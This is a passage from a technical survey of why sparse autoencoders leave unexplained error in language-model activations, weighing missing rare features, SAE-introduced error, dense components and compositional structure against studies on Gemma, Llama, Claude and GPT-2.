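| Wider dictionary, same L0 | Error keeps falling slowly as rarer features gain latents | Error falls slowly as more latents cover combinations or parts of a curve | Error falls less than it should, and may rise if training is too short | Error levels off once the SAE has learned the sparse part |
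| Higher L0, same width | Small fall at best, because the missing features still have no latents | Clear fall, because several latents can share one structure | Large fall only if L0 was too low | Gradual fall with no natural stopping point |
| Stronger encoder, same dictionary | Little change | Little change | Large fall if the encoder is at fault, little if the dictionary is | Little change |
| Different SAE architecture, same width and L0 | Little change | Large fall if the architecture suits the structure | Large fall if the architecture trains better | Fall if the architecture has a dense part, but little if the error is pure noise |
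| Trained network instead of a random one | Extra error on inputs with rare learned features | Extra error where training has built the structure | Similar error if both networks' codes are equally hard to learn | Similar error if it comes from the input or the network's design |
| Error removed from the network | Damage mainly on inputs with rare features | Damage mainly on tasks that use the structure | Damage wherever the SAE missed features, including common ones | Almost none for noise, widespread for dense activity that the network uses |

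Changing the SAE's width alone does little to distinguish these explanations. Rare features and compositional structure would both make the error fall slowly as width increases, and over a practical range of widths, either could make it appear to level off. Changing the architecture is more informative. If a new design with ordinary single-direction latents reduced the error to nearly zero at the same width and L0, it would show that the activations were sparse sums that the earlier SAE had failed to find. If only a design with a dense part did so, that would be evidence against the claim that activations are entirely sparse sums.

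If the error comes from failed optimisation, the fault could lie in the encoder or the dictionary, and a stronger encoder tests only the first possibility. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries of several Gemma SAEs but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for a good sparse sum separately for each activation. The FVU fell by only 3 to 5%. A weak encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the error in those SAEs, but the dictionary could still be. In synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a better search could not make up for directions that the SAE had learned wrongly.

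The comparison with a random network is harder to interpret, because even an untrained network passes on some of the structure of its input.

Researchers remove the error from a network by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction and letting the network finish its computation. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affected the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. This counts against the error being harmless noise, but almost any change to an activation does some damage, so the effect has to be compared with that of other changes. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work by Wes Gurnee, who found that substituting SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found no such gap when the random change pointed in the direction from one real activation to another.

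## What is the error made of?

Engels and colleagues propose a model in which an SAE can leave out part of an activation for three reasons. The SAE's dictionary may lack a latent for a feature that is present, the SAE may reconstruct the features it has learned inaccurately, or the activation may contain something other than a sum of a few directions. Only the third would contradict the full claim, so the makeup of the error matters as well as its size.

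### A model with three terms

Engels and colleagues write the activation as

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + Dense(x)

Each yᵢ is a feature direction, and wᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. Dense(x), the dense component, could be random noise, features that the network stores nonlinearly, or anything else that does not fit into a few dimensions. If it is zero or very small, the equation matches the full claim.

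The model assumes that an SAE with m latents learns the m most common features, but imperfectly, so that it reconstructs ŵᵢŷᵢ instead of wᵢyᵢ. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves

SAE error = Dense(x) + Introduced(x) + wₘ₊₁yₘ₊₁ + … + wₙyₙ

Introduced(x) is the sum of the differences wᵢyᵢ − ŵᵢŷᵢ over the features the SAE has learned. If a feature has strength 5 and the SAE estimates it as 4.5, the introduced error includes 0.5 times that feature's direction. The remaining terms are features the SAE hasn't learned. A wider dictionary should shrink them, but under the model, the dense component and the introduced error should stay about the same.

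### What a linear map can predict

Nobody can observe the three terms separately in a real network. Engels and colleagues instead used linear regression to measure how much of the error they could predict from the activation. They examined 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting each regression to 150,000 activations and scoring it on 97,000 others.

Their main regression fits a matrix B, plus an offset, to predict the SAE error from x. The prediction Bx is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. The R², averaged over the entries of the error vector, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents.

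A linear map can predict some of the SAE's error because the map has no limit on the number of directions it uses. If a missing feature has a direction that other features seldom use, the map can compute the feature's strength from the activation and supply the missing term. It can do the same for a dense component in directions that the sparse features don't use. It should predict introduced error less well, because that error depends on the SAE's nonlinear encoder. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

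The map seems to do more than undo shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the linear error only corrected this, it would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine close to 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5, which is roughly what missing features would produce. If the missing part is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and has a quarter of the whole activation's squared length, its cosine with the whole is exactly 0.5. The 10% may not be shrinkage either, since removing a perpendicular part with a fifth of the squared length shortens a vector by about 11%. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, measured shrinkage in Gemma Scope SAEs directly and found almost none.

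### Why the error's length is predictable

Engels and colleagues ran a separate regression to predict the squared length of the error. This worked much better. They report an R² of 0.70 to 0.95, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. The full activation predicted the error's length better than the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's own length or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

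The paper explains the result with a simplified case. Suppose the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared length of the sum is then w₁² + w₂² + …, which is not a linear function of the strengths wᵢ. But if each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ, then wᵢ² = sᵢwᵢ, because both sides are 0 when the feature is absent and sᵢ² when it is present. A linear probe that multiplies each wᵢ by sᵢ and adds the results therefore gives the squared length exactly. If two features have fixed strengths 2 and 3, the possible values of (w₁, w₂) are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), and the squared lengths are 0, 4, 9 and 13. The probe 2w₁ + 3w₂ gives the same four numbers.

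Engels and colleagues prove this for independent Bernoulli variables, which are the on-off strengths just described. When strengths vary, the prediction is good but imperfect. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, their formula gives a correlation of 6/√44, or about 0.90, and so an R² of 0.82. (The paper prints 0.73, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

Real feature directions overlap, so the proof does not apply to them exactly. Engels and colleagues checked whether the idea still works on reconstructions from one SAE, which are sparse sums of known and nearly perpendicular directions. They trained a probe to predict the squared length of these reconstructions. As they expected, the probe's overlap with each latent's direction was about equal to that latent's average activation.

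They then tested what a vector contains by trying to predict its squared length. The activation's squared length was almost perfectly predictable, which they found reassuring for the hypothesis that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. The linear error's squared length was also easy to predict, but the nonlinear error's was notably harder. They concluded that the nonlinear error probably isn't a sparse sum of the network's features.

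The test is not specific enough to support this conclusion. The proof doesn't assume sparsity, so an on-off feature present on half of all tokens passes as easily as one present on one in a million. A strength that is as often negative as positive, such as Gaussian noise centred on zero, fails because its square is uncorrelated with its value. A sparse sum can also fail. In the earlier example, two rare features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The squared length is 1 when either feature occurs alone, but the activation is 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. No linear function of the activation can equal 1 in both cases and 0 when neither feature is present. A high score therefore doesn't establish sparsity, and a low score might be due to overlapping directions.

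### How the two parts change with width

If the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, that error should not shrink much as the dictionary grows. To measure it, Engels and colleagues added the linear error to the SAE's reconstruction and calculated the share of the activation's variance still unexplained, which they call the nonlinear FVU. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0, but fell when more latents could be active. At four other layers it fell somewhat with width, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to show the trend clearly.

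These results allow a rough estimate of the three parts at layer 20. For the SAE with 16 thousand latents, about 60 of them active, Engels and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal. The total FVU of this SAE is 0.31 on the fitted curve, so each part is about 0.155. If the nonlinear part stays constant as the total falls towards the fitted floor of 0.186, a linear error of about 0.03 remains at very large widths. Under the three-part model, this remainder is the dense component, and the other 0.125 of the linear error at 16 thousand latents comes from missing features.

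| Dictionary width | Missing features | Dense component | Introduced error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.31 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.22 |
| Fitted limit | 0 | 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.19 |

On this reading, the SAE introduces more than four fifths of the floor, and only about 3% of the activation's variance is evidence against the full claim. That 3% is the difference between two extrapolations, and the estimated dense component would be zero if the true floor were 0.155 instead of 0.186.

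The same pattern appears on individual tokens. Engels and colleagues took pairs of layer 20 SAEs of different widths and tried to predict the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so for SAEs further apart in width, so large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly as small ones do. When they split the error on a sample of 100 tokens, the linear part shrank with width on most of them and the nonlinear part barely changed. Adding the size of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error to the prediction reduced the unexplained variance by up to another 5%.

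Engels and colleagues attribute this to the dense component and the introduced error, which stay about the same on each token. But part of it would occur whatever the cause, because the total error falls only from 0.31 to 0.22 over the whole range of widths, so most of a small SAE's error remains in a large one. Rare features could also produce the pattern, since a token that contains several features too rare for either SAE to learn would have a large error in both.

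### Do the linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind?

If the linear error contains more unlearned features than the nonlinear error, a new SAE should reconstruct it better. Engels and colleagues tested this on the layer 20 SAE with 16 thousand latents, because its linear and nonlinear errors are about the same size. They trained one new SAE on each error for about 100 million tokens, by which time both had converged. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error.

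They also scored how interpretable the new latents were by testing how well a language model's descriptions predicted when they were active. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, scores were about 5 percentage points higher for the SAE trained on the linear error.

Both differences go in the predicted direction, but they should be larger if the split cleanly separates missing features from the first SAE's mistakes. The new SAE explained less than half of the linear error, even though that part should consist largely of ordinary features that the first SAE had no latents for. It explained 41% of the nonlinear error, and its latents there were almost as interpretable as those for the linear error. The comparison used only one original SAE, so it can't show how the differences vary with width or layer.

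Both errors affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, but this does not show where the nonlinear error comes from. Adding the nonlinear error back to the SAE's reconstruction would help whether it contained information the SAE had omitted or cancelled mistakes the SAE had made.

Engels and colleagues also looked for the source of the nonlinear error in earlier parts of the network. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and two contributions computed within layer 20. SAE reconstructions of these inputs predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

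### Can linear regression separate the three parts?

To validate the method, Engels and colleagues needed activations with known components. They took real activations from layer 20, passed them through an SAE with 16 thousand latents, and treated the reconstructions as a new set of activations. These are sparse sums of known directions by construction. The team then created each kind of error artificially:

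- They removed latents from the dictionary to simulate missing features.
- They added Gaussian noise to the new activations to simulate a dense component.
- They added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to simulate introduced error.

The estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method largely separated the two kinds of noise, since activation noise had a correlation of only 0.14 with the estimated introduced error, and output noise had a correlation of only 0.10 with the estimated dense component. These correlations show that the estimates rise and fall with the true amounts, but not that they are the right size.

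The method failed on a second set of synthetic data. The activations were sparse sums of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, and the team simulated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions. The simulation included neither kind of noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many directions were missing. Instead, the unexplained variance followed a parabola, with the largest error when an intermediate number of directions were missing.

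A simple calculation accounts for the parabola. Suppose the missing features hold a share q of the variance, the SAE reconstructs all the others perfectly, and both groups are independent and spread evenly over all the dimensions. A linear map cannot then tell which group a movement along any direction came from. Its best guess at the missing part is q times the activation, and it leaves this much unexplained:

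nonlinear FVU = q(1 − q)

This is zero when nothing is missing or everything is, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the variance is missing. The R² for predicting the error vector equals q, the SAE's total FVU, so it falls as the SAE improves. Engels and colleagues observed this trend for both width and L0. The trend alone does not show that a dense component or introduced error makes up a growing share of the remaining error.

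The two features that share one dimension show the same effect without any averaging. Suppose the SAE has a latent for the first feature only, and so reconstructs ReLU(x). Its error is −1 when the second feature occurs alone and 0 otherwise. When the features are rare, the best linear prediction from x explains only about half of this error, so the other half is counted as nonlinear. But the activation is an exact sparse sum, and adding one more latent to the SAE would remove the entire error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicts about half of the nonlinear error. This matches the 50% measured at layer 20 and supports the warning about that figure.

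How much this matters for Gemma depends on how its features overlap. For evenly spread features, the formula gives a nonlinear FVU of 0.21 at 16 thousand latents and 0.17 at one million. The estimate from the real SAEs is lower, about 0.155, and barely changed with width. Real missing features are therefore easier to separate from learned ones than random directions would be, at least at this layer. But missing features alone could still produce a nonlinear error as large as the measured one. The strongest evidence that they don't is that the measured error did not noticeably shrink in wider SAEs, and that evidence comes from two layers.

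Engels and colleagues consider random vectors a poor imitation of activations, and other research supports this. That is a reasonable defence of the first validation, but this validation has its own bias. It represents the features that SAEs miss with directions that an SAE has already learned. If SAEs tend to miss features because their directions overlap heavily with others, using learned directions would make the regression look more reliable than it is.

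Shi and colleagues raise two further objections in their 2026 survey. One is that the R² for the error vector is an average of the R² values for its entries, which can differ from the share of the error's total variance that the regression explains. Suppose an error has two entries with variances of 9 and 1, and the regression explains 20% of the first and 80% of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 26% of the total variance. So the paper's summary that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable needs care, although the equal sizes of the linear and nonlinear errors support it for the SAE with 16 thousand latents.

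Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 70% of the activation variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and 78% in Gemma 2 2B. Their SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error along it, so the total FVU is smaller than the FVU for the rest of the activation, by a factor of about 3.3 in the 9B model and 4.6 in the 2B model. These ratios may not carry over to the dark matter experiments, which left out the first 200 tokens of each text. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the large values occur mainly at the first token, excluding that token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

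The other objection is that the split between linear and nonlinear error depends on a linear predictor. The nonlinear error is whatever that predictor misses, so it may not contain any features that the network stores nonlinearly. The linear error is predictable, but that doesn't show that it consists of interpretable features.

O'Neill and colleagues tested the link between linear error and missing features by giving the SAE fewer features to learn. They trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, and both the length and the direction of their error were harder to predict. They concluded that an SAE trained on one subject learns features that a general SAE leaves in the linear error. The gain in explained variance supports this, but the lower predictability is weaker evidence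 because the calculation above gives the same result for any SAE with a smaller error. They also report a higher nonlinear FVU, which is a share of the activation's variance. If the nonlinear error grew, the medical SAEs did more than remove linear error.

### What each part would mean for the full claim

The three terms have different consequences for the hypothesis, and the regression can assign each of them to the wrong place.

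| Part of the error | Where the regression should place it | If it makes up nearly all the error | How the regression could misplace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Linear error that shrinks with width | The full claim could be true, with a dictionary that is too small | Overlap with learned features moves some of it into the nonlinear error |
| Introduced error | Nonlinear error | The full claim could be true, and the SAE is at fault | Whatever a linear map can predict counts as linear |
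| Dense component | Linear error that remains at large widths | The full claim is false, unless the component is small noise | Whatever a linear map cannot predict counts as nonlinear |

The most important uncertainty is how to interpret the nonlinear error, because it accounts for most of the floor. In their appendix, Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE introduces most of this error. In the main text, they worry that it may consist of nonlinear transformations of features, which SAEs might never learn. The full claim is compatible with error introduced by the SAE, but not with nonlinear transformations that belong to the network's own activations. The regressions are consistent with both explanations. A stronger encoder hardly changed the nonlinear error, so if the SAE does introduce it, the dictionary is a more likely source than the encoder.

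The estimate of the dense component could be too high or too low. It assumes that a linear map can predict none of the introduced error. If a linear map can predict some of it, the estimate is too high, as Shi and colleagues and the original paper both note. The estimate is too low if some of the dense component is in the nonlinear error.

It may also be too low because SAEs reconstruct some dense activity. The three-part model assumes that a sparse dictionary can't learn any of the dense component, but many SAEs contain latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents come from the network or from SAE training. They removed the latents' directions from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE developed far fewer dense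 latents than the original. It also developed far fewer than an SAE trained after they removed the same number of ordinary latents' directions. If training alone produced dense latents, new ones should have appeared in other directions.

This kind of activity lies in a few directions, unlike the dense component in the model, which cannot fit into a few dimensions. This activity still conflicts with a full claim that requires every feature to be rare. The SAE reconstructs it, so it counts as explained variance rather than error. A small dense remainder therefore does not show that the activation contains little dense activity.

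Engels and colleagues proposed giving SAEs a small dense channel to handle structure that is hard to code sparsely. Deng, Jin and colleagues built one in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the nonlinear error had stayed constant as SAE width increased. The channel is a linear map that passes 24 dimensions of the activation alongside the sparse dictionary. With this channel, the SAE had up to 84% fewer dense latents, which suggests that a sparse dictionary without one uses part of its capacity to represent dense activity.

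## Could the error be a long tail of rare features?

SAE error would not count against the superposition hypothesis if it consisted of ordinary features too rare for the SAE to have learned. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, described such features in Anthropic's July 2024 update. An SAE had found 13 million features in Claude, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about its street intersections. Olah guessed there were at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. There might also be huge numbers of features that each help the network recall one memorised piece of text.

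Olah compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brighter stars, and called the features it misses a kind of dark matter. Without a far more efficient method, researchers may remain unable to extract features below a certain frequency.

This argument is about the number of features, and rare features could be numerous without holding much of the variance. Olah thought rare features might be the vast majority but less important because they are uncommon. The argument also assumes that everything Claude knows about has its own direction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a network could instead identify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state.

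### How common must a concept be?

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

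The researchers repeated the test with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. An SAE had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest SAE, which had 12 million working latents, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of working latents, the curves relating frequency to inclusion roughly coincided for all three SAEs. By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data would have to grow in proportion.

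This is good evidence that SAEs learn common features first, but the reason is less clear. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's own, so a rare concept may lack a latent because Claude never formed a feature for it. The frequencies are approximate because they come from a text search for each name, which counts every use of "lead" as the metal.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure with bird photographs. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and the SAE learned no latent for this attribute. None of the four images retrieved with the best-matching latent showed it.

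### A billion features under Zipf's law

Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that their result may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If feature frequencies follow this law, we can calculate how much error rare features could cause. We assume that a network has one billion on-off features of equal strength, whose directions overlap too little to matter, and that an SAE with N latents learns the N most common features perfectly. The variance of a rare on-off feature is almost exactly proportional to how often it is active, so the i-th most common feature contributes a share of the variance proportional to 1/i.

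The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is approximately ln N + 0.577. The unexplained share is therefore

FVU = (ln 10⁹ − ln N) / (ln 10⁹ + 0.577)

With 16 thousand latents, this is (20.7 − 9.7)/21.3, or about 52%. It falls to 32% with one million latents and 22% with ten million, and reaches zero only at a billion.

On a linear scale for width, this decline seems to reach a floor, since the first million latents explain 68% of the variance and the second million only another 3%. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, because each doubling of the width reduces the error by the same 3.3 percentage points. But the curve fitted to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B flattens even on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the width from 16 thousand latents reduces the error by 2.5 points, while the last doubling before one million reduces it by only 0.8. The exact form of Zipf's law therefore predicts the wrong shape as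 well as too much error.

A slightly steeper tail fits much better. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show that if feature frequency falls as 1/i^(1+α), with α above zero, the error falls as N^(−α). With an α of about 0.084, this power law passes through both ends of the Gemma curve. The table compares the three cases, including at widths above one million, which are beyond the range of the Gemma SAEs.

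| Dictionary width | Billion features, frequency 1/i | Steeper tail, frequency 1/i^1.084 | Gemma curve with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 thousand | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 131 thousand | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 million | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 100 million | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Over the measured range, the steeper tail gives an error curve almost indistinguishable from one with a floor of 0.19, although its error eventually reaches zero. So a long tail of rare features could produce the apparent floor, but only under demanding conditions. If all features were equally strong, the steeper tail would leave 42% of the variance unexplained at 16 thousand latents. To reduce this to 31%, the most common 16 thousand features would have to hold about 1.6 times as much variance as their frequencies imply. The tail would also have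 to be extremely long, because more than half of the variance missing at one million latents would belong to features ranked beyond the billionth.

### Do real frequencies follow such a curve?

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence in two Gemma Scope SAEs. They ranked the latents by how often each was active and measured how fast that frequency fell between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. With i as the rank, it fell as 1/i^0.74 in the SAE with 16 thousand latents and as 1/i^0.57 in the one with 32 thousand. They took this to suggest an α between 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these measurements correspond to α values of −0.26 and −0.43, and frequency falls more slowly than under Zipf's law.

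Such a slow decline can't continue far down the ranking if the features are equally strong. With an exponent of 0.74, a network whose 16 thousand most common features left 31% of the variance unexplained would have fewer than 100 thousand features in total. A dictionary with one million latents should then have almost no error, but the measured error is about 22%. Michaud and colleagues warn that feature frequencies can't be reliably inferred from latents, since an SAE may use several latents for one feature or one latent for several.

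A steady fall in error also doesn't prove that the SAE is finding rarer features. Michaud and colleagues also get a power law if the SAE uses its extra latents to cover a common multidimensional feature more finely. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features because a single common feature took up most of the latents. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. Templeton and colleagues found that larger SAEs trained on Claude both covered existing features more finely and found new ones. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, and the larger SAEs also had earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

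The Claude results also allow a rough estimate of how many rare features would be active on a token. If the frequency threshold for N latents is about 1/N, the i-th most common feature is active on about one token in i. In the billion-feature example, an average token would then have about 21 active features. About seven of these would each occur less than once in a million tokens.

That is hard to explain with features for things like individual coffee shops, because most sentences do not mention even one obscure shop, street or person, let alone seven on every token. Rare features could account for this much error only if most of them were of another kind, such as features for memorised phrases or for particular words in very specific contexts. Olah raised memorisation features only as a possibility.

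### Specialised SAEs and unusual inputs

If an SAE misses features because they are rare, training it on text where they are common should help. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (*Decoding Dark Matter*, 2024) tested this on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection. They then continued training an existing SAE on the retrieved text and, for comparison, trained a copy on the whole collection.

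To see which concepts each SAE covered, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promoted as the model's next word. The specialised SAE's lists included a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them physics terms. Its reconstructions also did less damage to the model's predictions at the same L0. Both SAEs had 16,384 latents, so the difference must come from the training text. The researchers found similar results for toxic text.

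This supports the view that the activations contain rare features that a sparse dictionary can represent, but it does not show that these features make up much of the error. The medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues are more relevant to that question because they explained more variance than general SAEs. But the medical text consisted mostly of exam questions in a uniform layout, so some of the gain may come from the text being less varied. Less varied text would be easier to reconstruct regardless of what causes the error.

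Unusual inputs provide weaker evidence. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories without typos, and trained SAEs on its activations. When they put a typo in every word of new stories, nearly 30% more latents became active over the course of a story. They also report that SAE error is often larger on unusual inputs.

Rare features would produce a larger error on unusual inputs, but this model's training data contained essentially no typos, so nothing in training would have led it to learn features for them. Typos may instead have moved its activations into regions where the SAE had no training data. Poor reconstruction of unusual text is therefore not reliable evidence that a model has learned rare features.

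### Does a network have room for the tail?

A layer with a few thousand dimensions would have to hold a billion features or more. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies the limits on this number by separating two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions. They are linearly accessible if, for each feature, a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the feature's strength to within some error ε.

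Compressed sensing shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for m features when at most k are active at once, but this result allows a nonlinear decoder. Garg and colleagues proved that linear access for every possible combination of k features needs more dimensions, at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). They also proved that on the order of k² log m dimensions is enough for a fixed ε.

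The sufficient condition holds because, if every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, k active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. The number of directions that can overlap this little grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The lower limit is harder to prove because a feature's readout direction may differ from the direction that represents it. Two features can be read perfectly even if their representation directions overlap strongly, as long as each readout direction is perpendicular to the other feature's representation direction.

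The total number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so it matters much less than the number active at once. With 100 active features and the formulas' unspecified constants set to 1, a nonlinear decoder needs about 1,600 dimensions for a billion features and about 2,300 for a trillion, both well within the 4,096 of a typical model. Linear access to a billion features needs far more, at least about 35,000 dimensions.

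That limit applies to the worst combination of features, which may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead how many dimensions are enough for a given combination to be readable with high probability, when the directions are random. Ignoring noise, the sufficient number is

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 20 active features out of a billion, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 4,200 dimensions. For a million features it gives about 3,100. The billion-feature example, with its 21 active features per token, would therefore just about fit in a typical model, even with a linear readout.

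Besides geometry, the number of weights limits how many features a network can have, because it needs weights to compute each one. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, cites evidence that the number of things a model can learn is proportional to the square of its activation dimension. If the constant of proportionality were 1, a model with 4,096 dimensions could learn about 17 million things.

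The steeper tail fitted to Gemma 2 9B requires well over a billion features. The model has 9 billion parameters, so that leaves fewer than nine per feature on average, which makes it implausible that rare, separately learned features account for most of the floor. Features built from shared parts would need fewer parameters, but the network would then be combining a smaller set of features, which is a different explanation of the error.

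### What the explanation leaves out

Rare features can explain only the part of the error that falls as the dictionary widens. A rough estimate, based on Engels and colleagues' regressions at layer 20, is that missing features account for 40% of the error at 16 thousand latents and about 15% at one million. Most of the rest is nonlinear error, which barely changed with width and so is unlikely to come mainly from missing features.

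Rare features also don't readily explain why the error in the GPT-4 fit falls when more latents can be active, because raising that limit doesn't add latents for the missing features.

An SAE may miss a rare feature for reasons other than having too few latents. In synthetic data, SAEs recover mainly the frequent features, and the training method can be the cause. Vompa suggests that language models may represent features too densely for a standard SAE encoder to detect, in which case adding latents would not recover them.

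Testing the rare-feature explanation by widening the dictionary takes a lot of compute, because the steeper tail and the curve with a floor differ by only 0.02 at ten million latents and about 0.04 at 100 million. Training on a narrow subject would take less. If a subject makes up a thousandth of general text, training only on that subject makes its concepts about a thousand times more common. By the rule from Claude, one million latents could then reach concepts that would otherwise need a billion. If the error on that subject still levelled off near the general floor, rare features could not be the main cause. The medical SAEs don't provide this test, because O'Neill and colleagues raised the target L0 along with the width, from 20 to about 650.

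Researchers could also measure error and count the concepts that have latents on the same series of SAEs, with L0 fixed and enough training at every width. If wider SAEs kept gaining latents for rarer concepts but the error did not fall, the tail would exist but would hold too little variance to explain the error floor.

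## Could features combine in ways a flat dictionary misses?

An SAE's dictionary is flat, meaning that it lists single directions without recording which of them belong together. A network's features may be more organised. They can form conjunctions such as "blue square" or hierarchies such as "short" under "starts with S", take up several dimensions each, or lie along a curve. Such structure contributes to the error floor only if an SAE cannot reconstruct it. Even when an SAE reconstructs it well, the latents may mislead anyone who reads them as the network's features.

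### Conjunctions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, reconstructs a blue square with two active latents, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Both reconstruct the input exactly, but a sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary even though it contains no new information.

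Conjunctions cause error when the SAE is not allowed enough active latents. If only one can be active, the dictionary of six loses either the colour or the shape, which is half the activation's squared length if the two are equally strong and perpendicular. Widening the dictionary removes this error, but the number of latents required grows quickly. If every activation combines ten attributes with ten possible values each, 100 latents are enough when ten can be active. When only five can be active, the SAE needs 500 latents, each standing for a pair of values, and when only one can be active, it needs ten billion.

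Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The larger SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. Adding these to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the new latents accounted for roughly half of the difference. The other latents mostly covered similar information more sparsely.

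The 10% shows that some of the smaller SAE's error came from information it had missed entirely. For example, one new latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error was 31% higher than the larger one's when that latent was active, compared with 21% higher otherwise. But transplanting latents also raises L0, which lowers error by itself, and a dictionary of 768 latents is no wider than GPT-2's activations. The result is therefore weak evidence about the error that remains at a million latents.

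Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 latent directions of the first, a large GPT-2 SAE. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four of its latents for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the second one.

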